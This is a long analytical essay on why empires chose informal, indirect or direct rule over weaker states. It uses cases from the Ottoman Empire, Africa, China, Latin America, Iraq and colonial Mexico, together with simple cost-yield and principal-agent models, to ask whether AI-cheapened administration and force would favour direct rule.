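Rival powers stood in the way of annexing the Ottoman Empire. Britain and France fought Russia in the Crimean War of 1853–56 to keep it from dominating the empire, and in the peace treaty the powers promised to respect Ottoman territory. Russia tried again in 1877. When its army came close to Constantinople early in 1878, British warships sailed through the Dardanelles, and that summer a congress in Berlin took back part of what Russia had won. Even with free clerks and policemen, a creditor state that tried to annex the Ottoman heartland would have faced a European war and would have been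 seizing revenues that the empire owed to other countries' bondholders.

Tunisia shows that a creditor's government could take control when major rivals did not object. It too was nominally Ottoman and bankrupt, and from 1869 a commission representing French, British and Italian creditors supervised its finances. At the Berlin congress of 1878, Britain and Germany told France they would not oppose a French takeover. France invaded in 1881, citing raids across the Algerian border, and imposed a protectorate that left the Tunisian ruler on his throne. Italy objected but could not stop France alone, and France had reason to hurry because it feared that Italy would take Tunisia first. There is no sign that Tunisia had become cheaper to govern between 1878 and 1881.

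Rivals could therefore push a government into annexation as well as hold it back. Gallagher and Robinson say that British ministers came to accept the scramble for Africa after 1888 as a painful necessity, because other powers threatened to close off territory where British merchants already traded. Africa differed from the Ottoman Empire largely because less was at stake. European governments could divide tropical Africa by treaty because none thought most of it worth a war. In 1884 the British Foreign Office was willing to leave the "territorial responsibilities" of West Africa to others so long as trade there stayed free. It was also willing to look for compensation in East Africa, which mattered more for the defence of India.

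The Chinese case is harder to attribute to a single cause. According to *British Informal Empire* (Dean, 1976), British policymakers constantly feared acquiring "another India" with all its problems and liabilities. This is about the most direct evidence for the cost explanation. The British also had cheaper means of influence. Britons came to lead the Imperial Maritime Customs Service, a Chinese government agency that collected a tariff fixed by treaty, so China could not protect its industries. British diplomats also won a series of trading privileges from the Chinese foreign office, which China had set up in 1861 partly under British pressure.

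Merchants in the treaty ports usually wanted more of these privileges and rarely asked for land. When some of them proposed in 1862 to make Shanghai a free port, the British minister and the Foreign Office turned them down. The plan needed China's consent, and diplomats thought forcing China to agree would harm trade in the long run.

Rivalry alone does not explain this restraint, because Dean finds no acute rivalry among the powers in China before 1870. They mostly worked together to make China keep its treaties, although British diplomats knew that seizing territory could set the powers against one another. By 1898, Germany, Russia, Britain and France had each taken a lease on a Chinese port, and none could take much more without provoking the others.

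The rewards were also disappointing. Dean cites a 1926 study that described China's foreign trade as strikingly small and unprofitable. Britain thus had at least three reasons not to annex China, and cheaper government would have removed only one.

### The Monroe Doctrine

Local resistance partly explains why Britain governed so little of South America in the first half of the nineteenth century. A British force seized Buenos Aires in 1806, but the inhabitants drove it out within weeks and defeated a second force the following year. British governments afterwards relied on recognition and commercial treaties. Later, Argentine and Brazilian landowners who depended on exports made coercion largely unnecessary. President James Monroe declared in 1823 that the Americas were closed to new European colonies, but the United States could not enforce this for several decades, so his declaration does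 not explain Britain's limited rule there in that period.

The doctrine was tested in Mexico after its government suspended payments on the foreign debt in 1861. Britain, France and Spain signed a treaty agreeing to occupy Mexico's ports until it paid, but not to take any territory. The British and Spanish left in 1862, once it was clear that Napoleon III meant to replace the Mexican government. He had more than 30,000 troops in the country when he made an Austrian archduke, Maximilian, emperor of Mexico in 1864.

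When the American Civil War ended the next year, Washington pressed France to leave. French troops were gone by March 1867, and in June the Mexican republicans shot Maximilian. France withdrew partly because of American pressure, but also because the guerrilla war was costing it a great deal and Prussia was becoming a threat in Europe.

After that, European governments collected debts in Latin America without trying to govern there. In 1902 Britain and Germany assured Washington that they would take no Venezuelan territory, blockaded the coast and settled for a share of the customs revenue. The doctrine did not restrain the United States, which occupied the Dominican Republic in 1916. Another state's navy held the European powers back, and spending less on their own officials would not have changed that.

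### British and French rule in Africa

Cost alone does not explain how much power European governments left to local rulers after annexation, though it is the usual explanation for leaving a lot. The development magazine D+C, for example, traces indirect rule to taxpayers at home who would not pay to administer distant colonies. But French taxpayers would not pay either, and French colonies also had to live on their own revenue, yet France treated African rulers differently from Britain.

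The political scientist Carl Müller-Crepon tested this in research he summarizes in the African Economic History Network article *Continuity or Change?*. Under French rule, seven in ten of the lines of succession of precolonial African states ended, twice the proportion under British rule. In local administrative records from eight British colonies, he also found that British officials put in less administrative effort and gave more power to native authorities where Africans already had centralized institutions. He found no such pattern in the French colonies.

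He offers three reasons for the difference. French administrations followed a centralized blueprint, they brought a republican ideology that aimed to transform the societies they ruled, and they had more administrative resources than the British. The third reason supports the cost explanation, since a government with more staff can do without chiefs. The other two do not depend on cost. The comparison cannot cleanly separate their effects, because all three were present in the French empire.

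The measure is also limited because, as *Traditional institutions in Africa*, a later study, notes, colonial governments altered and even invented the institutions they claimed to preserve. A dynasty that survived under the British may therefore have kept its title but lost most of its power. Still, both empires had cheap, obedient local rulers available, and the French removed them far more often. So a colonial power's ideas about government can lead to direct rule even where indirect rule would cost less.

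### Where expense did hold governments back

The best evidence for the cost explanation comes from tropical Africa in the 1880s. Gallagher and Robinson describe three ways British ministers tried to avoid paying for government there. Britain recognized other countries' territorial claims in exchange for free trade, which left those countries to pay for governing the territory. It agreed spheres of influence and protectorates, which carried no duty to administer them until international law changed after 1885. And between 1881 and 1889 it chartered private companies to govern new territories at their own expense.

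Expense and rivalry both influenced Britain's decisions about Nyasaland, now Malawi. In 1888 missionaries there wanted British help, but the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, refused to risk "tremendous sacrifices for a very doubtful gain". A Portuguese expedition advanced into the region in 1889, which gave Salisbury a reason to act because Britain now stood to lose it to a rival. Cecil Rhodes's British South Africa Company made acting easier by agreeing to contribute £10,000 a year to the administration. By 1891 Nyasaland was a British protectorate.

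The historian John Darwin, in work that Attard discusses, doubts that "restraint" is the right word for what happened elsewhere. He thinks that where Victorian governments used informal empire, it was the most influence they could get and less than they wanted. On this view, Britain stopped short of governing China or the Ottoman Empire because it lacked the power to overcome the armies and rival states that would have opposed it, not because it disliked the expense. Cheaper soldiers might have changed that, but only if Britain's opponents did not have them too.

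Cost was thus a real but usually secondary restraint on annexation. It largely explains why governments tried informal control first and why they put off annexing poor territories that nobody was prepared to fight over. It explains far less about why they did not annex the states where creditors had the most at stake. Free administration might have made Nyasaland a protectorate in 1888 instead of 1891, but it would not have kept Russia and Britain from fighting over Constantinople, and it would have given Britain little in Argentina that it was not already getting through trade.

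## When does a fall in the cost of rule make direct rule the better choice?

A government that could either control a weaker state informally or rule it directly has to compare what it would gain and what it would pay in each case. Cheaper clerks and soldiers change only part of that comparison. The condition below gives a rough way to see when the change is large enough to matter. It is a simplification made for this question and does not come from the literature. Direct rule pays more when

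Y_D − Y_I > (C_D − C_I) + R

Y_D and Y_I stand for the yearly yields of direct rule and informal control, C_D and C_I for their yearly costs, and R for the yearly residual costs of ruling openly. The left side is the extra yield from direct rule, and the right side is its extra cost.

A revolt adds to both C and R. The pay and equipment of the troops who suppress it belong in C, because machines might do their work for less. The trade and crops that the fighting destroys belong in R, as do opposition at home and wars against rivals. Only the ruler's own gains and payments count. French taxpayers did not pay the officials of French West Africa, for example, so France would count those salaries only as revenue it could not take for itself.

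### A worked example

The figures in this table are invented. They could be millions of pounds a year.

| Case | Y_D | Y_I | C_D | C_I | R | Extra yield | Extra cost, with R | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 30 | 50 | 5 | 0 | 30 | 45 | Informal control |
| Both costs fall by 80% | 60 | 30 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 30 | 9 | Direct rule |
| Same fall, with residual costs | 60 | 30 | 10 | 1 | 25 | 30 | 34 | Informal control |
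| Same fall, with better monitoring of the debtor | 60 | 55 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 9 | Informal control |

Informal control initially leaves the ruler 25 a year after costs, and direct rule leaves 10. Cutting the costs of both by 80 per cent raises these figures to 29 and 50, which makes direct rule the better choice. The cut saves 40 under direct rule but only 4 under informal control, because direct rule cost so much more to begin with.

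If R is 25, direct rule leaves only 25, and informal control is again the better choice. Informal control is also better if R is zero but the same technology lets a creditor collect more without governing, for instance by catching customs officers who under-report receipts. In the table, this raises Y_I to 55.

With no residual costs (R = 0), a cut of just over a third would make direct rule the better choice. With R at 25, the cut would have to exceed 89 per cent. With R at 30 or more, no cut would be enough, because the extra yield is only 30. As both costs approach zero, the condition becomes Y_D − Y_I > R, so even a ruler whose administrators and soldiers were free would do better with direct rule only if its extra yield exceeded its residual costs.

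Assuming an equal cut in every cost favours direct rule. If soldiers made up 82 per cent of C_D, as they did of French spending on the empire, and AI saved nothing on soldiers but 80 per cent on everything else, C_D would fall only from 50 to 42.8. With C_I down to 1, the extra cost of direct rule would be 41.8, well above the extra yield of 30.

A ruler can also leave a territory alone, and cheaper rule might change that choice too. Suppose a poor country would yield 15 under direct rule, which costs 50, and 3 under informal control, which costs 5. Both would lose money, so the ruler leaves the country independent. If both costs fell by 80 per cent, direct rule would leave a surplus of 5 and informal control 2, so the country could go straight from independence to direct rule.

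The condition takes Y_I, the yield of informal control, as given, but Y_I depends on how hard a local ruler works for the foreign power. The ruler's effort depends in turn on what the foreign power can see, promise and threaten.

### The local ruler as an agent

The economists Padró i Miquel and Yared, in *The Political Economy of Indirect Control* (2012), analyse this relationship as a repeated principal-agent problem. The principal is a government. The agent is a local ruler who can prevent "disturbances" (their term for riots, raids, terrorism and tax evasion) better than the government can, because he knows more about where they come from. Each period runs as follows.

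1. The government decides whether to intervene or leave the job to the local ruler.
2. If it leaves the job to him, he decides whether to make an effort. Effort costs him something, and the government cannot see it.
3. A disturbance occurs. Its size depends partly on chance, but large disturbances are more likely if he made no effort. The government sees the size and suffers the damage.
4. If the government intervenes instead, it controls disturbances itself and chooses how much force to use.

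A government may use some force to keep order, such as a curfew in the districts where riots usually start. It may also use more force than it needs for that, for example by extending the curfew to a whole region and destroying property. The extra force does little to prevent riots, and it harms both sides.

Both sides do better if the local ruler works than if the government intervenes, but the government would rather intervene than rely on a local ruler who does nothing. If they dealt with each other only once, he would have no reason to work. The government would expect this and intervene with the minimum of force. Padró i Miquel and Yared call this outcome direct control. When the relationship continues, the government can threaten to punish him for large disturbances, and he may work as a result.

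Neither the government nor the local ruler can bind itself to its promises. If the government could, it would threaten a harsh intervention that never ended, a threat so frightening that it could overlook many disturbances before intervening. But a local ruler would not believe this threat, because once the intervention began, the government would do better to drop the extra force. The government will use extra force only if it expects to have a cooperative local ruler again afterwards, so its interventions have to end.

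In the long run the two sides alternate between cooperation and punishment. The local ruler works until a disturbance exceeds some threshold. The government then intervenes at a fixed intensity, with some chance in each period of stopping and returning to cooperation. Since the local ruler works throughout the cooperative periods, every disturbance that triggers an intervention is bad luck. The government punishes him anyway, because he would stop working if it forgave every disturbance.

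Two equations hold this pattern together. The local ruler's is

β × (p_work − p_idle) × (U_C − U_P) = η

Here η is the cost of effort, and β, which is below 1, is the weight each side gives to the next period relative to this one. The two probabilities are his chances of staying below the threshold if he works and if he does not. U_C and U_P are the values to him of being in a cooperative period and a punishment period. The equation sets the cost of effort equal to what he gains by making punishment less likely. A worse punishment lowers U_P, so the government can raise the threshold and still keep him working.

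The government's equation, rearranged from the model, is

A × i = β × (1 − d) × (J_C − J_P)

A is the cost of a unit of extra force, i is the amount used, and d is the probability that the intervention continues into the next period. J_C and J_P are what cooperation and punishment are worth to the government. The left side is what the extra force costs today, and the right side is the expected benefit of getting cooperation back. If the value of cooperation stays the same, a government that uses more force has to make its interventions shorter.

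Padró i Miquel and Yared find the same cycle on Rome's German frontier. In AD 9 the Cherusci, led by Arminius, destroyed three Roman legions. Arminius was a nobleman whom Rome had made a citizen and expected to help keep the peace. Rome responded with a brutal campaign in AD 14–16. Emperor Tiberius then recalled his general and went back to holding the tribes responsible for raids from their land. Further raids and punitive expeditions followed in AD 21, 42 and 50, and Rome later made a nephew of Arminius king of the Cherusci. Padró i Miquel and Yared chose such cases to illustrate their model, so the fit is not a test of it.

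### What cheaper force does

When A falls, the government uses more force in each intervention but intervenes less often. The harsher threat gives the local ruler a stronger reason to work, so the government can overlook more disturbances. Interventions may become longer or shorter.

The government has two ways to make a punishment worse, since it can use more force or keep the intervention going for longer. It chooses the intensity at which both cost it the same for each unit of harm they do to the local ruler:

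A ÷ g′(i) = (D + A × i) ÷ (g(i) − η)

In this equation, g(i) is his loss in each period of intervention, and g′(i) is the additional loss from slightly more force. D is his advantage, the extra damage the government suffers from disturbances when it does the job itself.

Suppose D is 6 and the local ruler loses 1 from effort and 2 + 2√i from each period of intervention at intensity i. If A is 1, the best intensity is 4. If A falls to 0.3, the best intensity is 16. The government then spends 4.8 on extra force in each period of intervention, up from 4, although each unit is 70 per cent cheaper. The local ruler's discounted average loss per period, counted from the start of an intervention, rises from 4 to 6. Because the threat is worse, the government needs to intervene less often.

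In this model, cheaper force strengthens indirect control. The government pays for extra force to get the local ruler back to work, not to establish permanent direct rule. If it meant to govern without him from then on, it would gain nothing by punishing him and would use only the force it needed to keep order.

A is also different from C_D. Drones that make a punitive raid cheaper would lower A, while software that let a foreign power run the tax office itself would lower C_D and, in the model, reduce the local ruler's advantage. A forecast that AI will make "force" cheaper could refer to either change, and the two affect the choice differently.

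The model produces permanent direct control in one situation, when extra force adds little to what the local ruler already suffers under an ordinary intervention. Threatening more force then does not help, so the government ends up doing the job itself.

Padró i Miquel and Yared also apply the model to Israel's rising use of force in the Palestinian territories after 1996. They suggest that force may have become less costly for Israel after September 2001, as American opinion grew more tolerant of it. They also point to an increase in suicide bombings, which raised the damage from disturbances, and to the Palestinian Authority's loss of popularity, which made effort more costly for it. All three changes would raise the intensity of force in the model, so the case cannot isolate the effect of cheaper force. As they acknowledge, the model also cannot explain how indirect control begins or ends,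 because it holds conditions fixed.

### Fines and replacements

A foreign power can also use money. Padró i Miquel and Yared show that if both sides care enough about the future, payments for good behaviour can sometimes sustain cooperation without interventions. The government in their model intervenes because it can take only so much from the local ruler. If it could fine him without limit, it would always prefer to do that, since it would receive the fine but would have to pay for an expedition.

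This helps explain why financial control works and when it fails. In 1916 the United States in effect fined the Dominican government by withholding its customs revenue, and it had no larger fine to impose when President Henríquez refused to give in. The occupation that followed was temporary and left the receivership in place, so it was more like one of the model's long interventions than an annexation.

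Siroky and Mueller argue that indirect rule works as long as the central power has a monopoly over the local ruler's revenue. The ruler then depends on that power to fund the public services and favours that are a main source of his legitimacy. A customs receiver nearly has such a monopoly in a country that relies on trade taxes. By the same reasoning, a rival lender could weaken financial control by offering the debtor another source of money.

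The government can also threaten to replace the local ruler. In the model, it punishes only by replacement when the cost of replacement is below a cut-off, and only by intervention when the cost is above it. AI might lower this cost, for example by keeping the records that a new ruler would need. That would favour informal control with frequent dismissals.

The model assumes that every local ruler is as capable as the last, but when Britain and France replaced Ismail with Tewfik, Tewfik proved less capable. The model also does not allow replacement and intervention to be used together, as Russia did in Chechnya when it fought a second war from 1999 and installed Akhmad Kadyrov.

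### If AI could do the local ruler's work

Padró i Miquel and Yared do not discuss AI, so this application is an inference. In their model, the government delegates because the local ruler has an advantage. Suppose AI translation, surveillance and record-keeping cut that advantage from 6 to 2 in the example above, while A stays at 1. The best intensity of force then falls from 4 to 1, and the local ruler's average loss from the start of an intervention falls from 4 to 3.

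The threat of punishment weakens because the government has less to gain from getting the intermediary back and so will sacrifice less to punish him. It then has to intervene after smaller disturbances to keep him working. Once he has no advantage over direct rule, the government has no reason to delegate. Permanent direct rule might therefore follow a period of milder but more frequent interventions.

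The armed groups in eastern Congo followed a broadly similar course. *On the Origins of Direct Rule* interprets indirect rule there as temporary, lasting until the rulers have the skill to replace local elites.

The model also leaves out rival powers and voters at home. A foreign power that no longer needed the local ruler would still have to compare its gain from removing him with R.

### If AI could watch the local ruler

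Suppose instead that AI let the government see how hard the local ruler was working, but he remained better at the job than the government. Padró i Miquel and Yared do not analyse this case either. The government could punish him for idleness but not for bad luck. In the example, effort costs him 1 a period and direct control with minimum force costs him 2, so he would keep working if he gave the next period at least half the weight of the present one. The government would get the full benefit of his advantage without ever having to intervene. Y_I would rise and C_I would fall, which favours informal control.

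Garfias and Sellars (2021), in *Fiscal Legibility and State Development*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They study a ruler who depends on a local intermediary to collect taxes. Revenue is high only if the local economy has a good year and the intermediary makes an effort. The ruler can't observe either directly, but receives a signal about the economy that is sometimes wrong.

In this model, the ruler can motivate the intermediary only with a bonus under indirect rule, but can also threaten to dismiss him under direct rule. The threat allows a smaller bonus, but the ruler will sometimes dismiss someone who worked hard and then have to pay for a replacement. The chance of this mistake in any year is (1 − p) × (1 − q), where p is the probability of a good year and q is the accuracy of the signal. If half of all years are good, the chance is 20 per cent when the signal is right 60 per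 cent of the time, and 2.5 per cent when it is right 95 per cent of the time. Above some level of accuracy, direct rule becomes the better choice for the ruler.

One piece of evidence comes from colonial Mexico, where miners began refining silver with mercury in the 1550s. The Spanish Crown controlled the sale of mercury, and the ratio of mercury to silver was well known, so the Crown could estimate how much silver each district produced. Much of the colony was then under *encomiendas*, grants that let colonists collect tribute and labour in return for keeping order. The Crown was gradually replacing these with salaried officials whom it could hire and fire. After the new process arrived, the share of *encomiendas* replaced in this way rose by about 15 percentage points more in mining districts than elsewhere.

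Mining districts had also become more valuable, which could have attracted the Crown even if it could not observe their output. Garfias and Sellars tested this by looking at booms in cochineal, a dye. These booms raised revenue without making production easier to observe, and they did not lead to more direct rule, so better information is the more likely explanation.

The two models differ partly because Spain already claimed sovereignty over Mexico and could appoint its own officials there. A creditor monitoring an independent country's customs houses from abroad may learn that a collector is cheating, but it cannot dismiss him. It can only press his government to do so, which raises Y_I. To dismiss him itself, it would have to take over part of the state and bear any residual costs that followed. Monitoring therefore favours direct rule most where the ruler already has legal authority,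 as a national government does over its own provinces.

The Mexican model also distinguishes costs that a ruler pays once from costs that recur. Moving to direct rule carries a one-off cost, κ, which includes overcoming the local elites who stand to lose from it. The yearly gain from direct rule must exceed (1 − β) × κ to justify the move. After the 80 per cent fall in costs in the table, direct rule is worth 21 a year more than informal control if R is zero. A ruler with β at 0.95 would accept a one-off cost of up to 420 for that gain, but a recurring cost above 21 a year would deter him. A short war of conquest may therefore deter a patient ruler much less than permanent hostility from other states.

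In Mexico, the mercury process had a smaller effect where the threat of rebellion made the Crown's move to direct rule harder. An earlier paper, Garfias and Sellars (2017), connects that move with rebellion and with local elites' incentives to resist it.

A foreign power that governs without local rulers needs agents of its own. Hill, in *The Agency Problem of Empire*, finds that how Britain paid its governors and how well it could get information about them varied with European death rates in each region. These arrangements persisted even when local conditions changed. C_D should include the cost of supervising governors, or of supervising any AI systems that replaced them, since the loyalty of those systems is also uncertain.

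### Whether there is a government to rule through

In *An Institutional Theory of Direct and Indirect Rule*, John Gerring and his co-authors expect societies that are already centralised to be ruled indirectly. They treat prior centralisation as one important and persistent factor among many, and examine the pattern in the age of imperialism and within present-day states.

The cost-yield condition can produce the same result. A central government that already collects taxes and commands obedience can deliver more to a foreign power, which raises Y_I, and needs less supervision, which lowers C_I. Both changes favour informal control or indirect rule. South-eastern Nigeria had no such government, and the African Economic History Network describes the warrant chiefs there as part of a more direct system.

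But a central government can also make direct rule cheaper, because a conqueror can take over its tax rolls and offices. Suppose that, at the starting point in the table, a working central government adds 15 to Y_I and takes 20 off C_D. The extra yield from direct rule is then 15 and its extra cost is 25, so informal control is still better. If the central government takes 35 off C_D instead, the extra cost is 10 and direct rule is better. Their hypothesis follows from the condition only if existing institutions help a power that rules through them more than one that takes them over.

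The French colonies in Africa, which did not follow the expected pattern, are a harder case. France's greater administrative resources fit the condition easily. Its republican ideology fits only if Y_D includes the value French officials placed on transforming African societies. If yield can include anything a ruler wants, the condition can explain every outcome after the fact. It makes a prediction only if someone estimates the yields and costs before knowing what the ruler chose.

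The institutional theory implies that AI would save a foreign power the most administrative work in places without a central government, where it would have to build the most from nothing. But strong powers already tended to rule those places more directly. Most states today have ministries, tax offices and police that a foreign power could press to do what it wants. If administration became cheaper, the foreign power would replace these institutions only if it could then get substantially more out of the country than they could deliver.

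Popular resistance is harder to include in the condition because theorists disagree about its effect. Some expect direct rule where mass resistance is especially unlikely, and others expect it where such resistance is especially likely. Broman (2023), in *Indirect rule and mass threat*, uses a formal model to argue that both can be right, because rulers can choose direct rule for two separate political reasons.

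The condition allows for something similar. Direct rule is more attractive when resistance is unlikely, because R is small. Likely resistance makes R large, but the same unrest may prevent a collaborator from delivering what the foreign power wants, as happened to Tewfik in Egypt. In the table, informal control is better when costs have fallen by 80 per cent and R is 25. If unrest raised R to 35 and left Y_I at 30, informal control would be better by a wider margin. If unrest also cut Y_I to 10, direct rule would yield 50 more than informal control and cost 44 more, so the foreign power would do better to take over.

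## What happened when rule became cheaper in the past?

When rule became cheaper in the past, some rulers turned to direct rule and others still governed through local intermediaries. European states annexed most of Africa after medicine, steamships and guns had made conquest cheap, but they left much of the daily governing to chiefs. In the 1920s Britain found a cheaper way to hold Iraq and used it to support an Iraqi king. By contrast, the Spanish Crown in Mexico and armed groups in eastern Congo replaced the intermediaries they had ruled through. Other things changed at the same time in each of these places, so working out how much the savings mattered takes some care.

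### Steamships, quinine and guns in Africa

By one count, Europeans and their descendants controlled 35 per cent of the world's land in 1800 and 84.4 per cent in 1914. Historians had mostly explained this expansion by the motives of explorers, missionaries, merchants and ministers. In his 1981 book *The Tools of Empire*, the historian Daniel Headrick asked how Europeans were able to do it. He restates his answer in *Imperialism and Technology*, the introduction to a later book, where he argues that technology was necessary for the conquests in Africa and Asia but does not explain them by itself.

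Disease had long kept Europeans close to the African coast. Of 48 Europeans who went up the Niger by steamboat in 1832, only nine came home. In 1854 another crew took quinine every day to prevent malaria, and all twelve Europeans survived. Steam gunboats could enter rivers and shallow waters that sailing ships could not. With the telegraph, an order from London reached India in hours instead of months. Soldiers could reload the new breech-loading rifles lying down, and the Maxim gun of 1884 fired hundreds of rounds a minute. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army killed more than 10,000 men and lost about fifty.

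Technology alone does not explain the timing. Quinine and river steamers were available by the 1850s, but Europeans took most of the African interior after 1880. *Imperialism and War Technology*, a summary of an article Headrick published in 1979, lists the causes other historians preferred. Some stressed international rivalry, unstable frontiers and the wish to distract people from problems at home, while others stressed raw materials, markets and investment. Gallagher and Robinson thought that rivals' claims drove Britain's part in the scramble after 1888.

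The same tools led to a different result in China, where Britain gained mostly informal control. In 1841 the British steamer *Nemesis* attacked forts and junks in the rivers near Canton, in waters too shallow for large warships. The war ended the next year with a treaty that opened five ports to British trade and gave Britain Hong Kong.

The timing probably depended on both rivalry and new technology. Rivalry alone doesn't explain it, because Britain and France had been rivals for centuries without racing each other into central Africa. They could hardly have done so while malaria killed most of the people they sent. New technology made expansion into the interior cheap enough for ministers to fund, and rivalry led them to fund it in the 1880s and 1890s.

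The partition of Africa among European states changed who held legal title to territory far more than it changed who governed it. Rifles and quinine made it easier to defeat African armies and to keep European officials alive at their posts. But they did not help officials learn who owned which field or who could afford to pay tax, and there were still very few officials. Chiefs therefore went on collecting taxes and settling disputes in much of the continent.

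The military advantage did not last, either. Headrick notes that by about 1900, people outside Europe were acquiring similar weapons and learning similar tactics. Ethiopia had already defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896 with imported rifles and artillery, and it stayed independent for another forty years.

### Air control in Iraq

Britain took Iraq from the Ottoman Empire during the First World War and at first governed it fairly directly, with British political officers in charge of the districts. In the summer of 1920 much of the country rose against them. Britain needed nineteen extra Indian Army battalions and two more squadrons of aircraft to suppress the revolt. Britain's forces had 1,040 men killed or missing and 1,228 wounded, and the campaign cost about £40 million.

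A few months earlier, Winston Churchill, the minister for both war and air, had asked whether the Royal Air Force (RAF) could take over military control of the country at lower cost. The air staff's reply, the *Memorandum with Covering Minute by the Chief of Air Staff*, outlined a scheme for doing so. The chief of the air staff, Hugh Trenchard, also asked the army how many fighting troops it would still have to supply. Aircraft had just helped defeat a rebel leader in British Somaliland for about £80,000. The RAF emphasized this success, although most of its flights there had supported troops on the ground.

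In March 1921 Churchill, now colonial secretary, held a conference in Cairo, which decided that the RAF would take command in Iraq and that Britain would back Prince Faisal as the country's king. Faisal had been an Arab ally in the war, and the French had since driven him out of Syria. He became king in August 1921, and the RAF took command in October 1922.

Air control relied on punishment. When a tribe refused to pay tax or sheltered raiders, the British could threaten to bomb its villages and herds, then bomb them until its leaders gave in. Pilots couldn't tell from the air who had refused to pay, so intelligence officers in the districts told them. The RAF also relied on armoured cars, local levies and some infantry.

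Ministers gave Parliament the costs in three written answers, published in Hansard, its official record. The answer for 2 March 1926 gives the army's spending, another gives the air force's, and a later one gives the total cost to Britain and the strength of the garrison.

| Financial year | Army (£m) | Air force (£m) | Total cost to Britain (£m) | Infantry battalions at start of year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
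| 1920–21 | 37.1 | 1.1 | not given | not given |
| 1921–22 | 19.3 | 1.3 | 20.7 | 43 |
| 1922–23 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 7.2 | 15 |
| 1923–24 | 0.5 | 3.6 | 5.7 | 13 |
| 1924–25 | 0.3 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 8 |
| 1925–26 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8 |
| 1926–27 | not given | not given | 3.4 | 8 |
| 1927–28 | not given | not given | 2.1 | 5 |

The army's figure for 1920–21 includes spending in Persia. From 1922–23, the two services' spending adds up to less than the total, probably because the army's figures exclude Indian troops from October 1922 onward.

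Aircraft account for only part of these savings. Britain's yearly cost fell by £18.6 million between 1921–22 and 1927–28. Almost three-quarters of that fall had come by 1922–23, and the RAF was in command for only the second half of that year. Britain had already cut its infantry from 43 battalions to 15 by April 1922. Many of those battalions had come to suppress a revolt and would have left under any plan. Still, ministers would probably not have cut the garrison to five battalions by 1927 without something to replace the army.

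Britain also passed some of the cost to Iraq. The Iraqi government paid about 2 per cent of the combined military bill in 1921–22 and 34 per cent in 1927–28, and its army grew from three infantry battalions to seven between 1922 and 1927. So Iraqi soldiers and taxpayers were replacing British ones while the RAF was credited with saving money.

British control became less direct during these years. *Advancing Deterrence and Eradicating Agency* calls the kingdom that replaced Britain's first plan for Iraq "semi-independent". In a 1922 treaty, Faisal agreed to follow British advice on foreign and financial matters that affected Britain's interests. A second treaty in 1930 prepared for independence in 1932 and let Britain keep two air bases. When politicians and officers hostile to Britain seized power in 1941, British troops landed at Basra, defeated them and restored a friendly government.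 Cheaper force had made the threat of intervention more useful for keeping a cooperative local government, which is close to what Padró i Miquel and Yared's model predicts.

Britain moved away from direct rule in Iraq for reasons other than aircraft. The revolt had shown how strongly Iraqis would resist British officials, and the Treasury was short of money after the war. Britain also held Iraq under a League of Nations mandate, which obliged it to prepare the country for independence. According to the RAF Museum's *British Military Aviation in 1922*, Turkey massed troops on Iraq's border and sent in irregular fighters, who worked with local Kurdish tribes. Britain had more need of Iraqi support while that threat lasted.

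The case nevertheless counts against a simple prediction that cheaper force brings direct rule. Britain could have used the same aircraft to protect British district officers, but it used them to protect Faisal's government. It could use bombers to punish a tribe for not paying its taxes, but not to work out what the tribe owed, hear a land dispute or give Iraqis a reason to accept the government. Headrick finds a similar limit in wars after 1946, in which France, the Soviet Union and the United States all controlled the air but lost on the ground to insurgents with weak air defences.

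### Population collapse in colonial Mexico

Within a century of the Spanish conquest, disease and drought had killed around 90 per cent of the indigenous population of central Mexico. In *From Conquest to Centralization*, Garfias and Sellars (2017) argue that this population collapse helped the Crown replace the *encomenderos*, colonists with rights to indigenous labour and tribute, with salaried officials.

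The Crown had wanted to do this for decades. It first tried to restrict the *encomenderos* in 1523, two years after the conquest, and tried again with the New Laws of 1542. The *encomenderos* in Peru then revolted, overthrew the colonial government and executed the viceroy, and the king backed down. The Crown also needed these men, because they lived near their districts, knew the people there and could put down an uprising quickly.

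Garfias and Sellars think population loss weakened the *encomenderos* in two ways. First, the Crown had less need of the local defence they provided, because there were fewer people to rebel and the survivors had lost many of the institutions through which they might have organised. Second, their grants lost value, because tribute was a fixed charge on each household. This left them with less money to raise an army and less reason to fight for what remained, particularly if they could go into farming or mining.

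To test this, Garfias and Sellars used the historian Peter Gerhard's guides to colonial Mexico. For each district they calculated the share of *encomiendas* that the Crown had taken over by 1550, 1570, 1600 and 1645. They then estimated an equation of this form:

Direct rule = β × log(population) + district effect + year effect + controls

The district effect removes lasting differences between places, such as terrain, and the year effect removes trends common to the whole colony. The regression therefore compares changes, to see whether the Crown took over more *encomiendas* where population fell further. In a sample of 137 districts, β was −0.095. When a district's population fell by about 60 per cent (one standard deviation of the changes within districts), the Crown's share rose by 8.4 percentage points.

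This comparison could mislead if the form of rule affected the death rate. *Encomenderos* overworked people and took their food, so districts that stayed under private control may have lost more people. The comparison would then understate the effect Garfias and Sellars were looking for.

Garfias and Sellars therefore made a second estimate from the weather. Many of the deaths came from *cocoliztli*, a disease that rodents probably carried. Drought crowded the rodents around food and water, where the infection spread among them. When the rains returned, the rodents multiplied and moved into fields and houses. Tree rings show where a severe drought gave way to heavy rain just before an outbreak. Districts with a larger swing from drought to rain lost more people, and Garfias and Sellars used only the population loss associated with these swings to estimate its effect on direct rule. In this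 estimate, the same 60 per cent fall in population raised the Crown's share by 29 points.

The second figure is very uncertain, with a standard error that implies a range of roughly 7 to 53 points. It also depends on the assumption that this weather affected the form of rule only through the number of people who died. But a drought that ruined the harvest could also have impoverished an *encomendero* directly. Garfias and Sellars control for each district's average conditions and how much they varied, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Both estimates show an effect in the same direction, but its size is uncertain.

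The *encomienda* lasted well into the eighteenth century in Yucatán, where the indigenous population stayed relatively dense. That fits the argument, but Yucatán also had poor soil and few precious metals, so the Crown had little except tribute to offer the Spanish settlers it wanted there. The weather estimate does not cover Yucatán because the region has no usable tree rings.

Population loss reduced the force that direct rule required and made the one-time task of overcoming the *encomenderos* easier, though it did not make clerks or soldiers any cheaper. It also cut the tribute the Crown could collect, so direct rule spread while the immediate revenue from it was falling. The danger of resistance had evidently been a serious obstacle.

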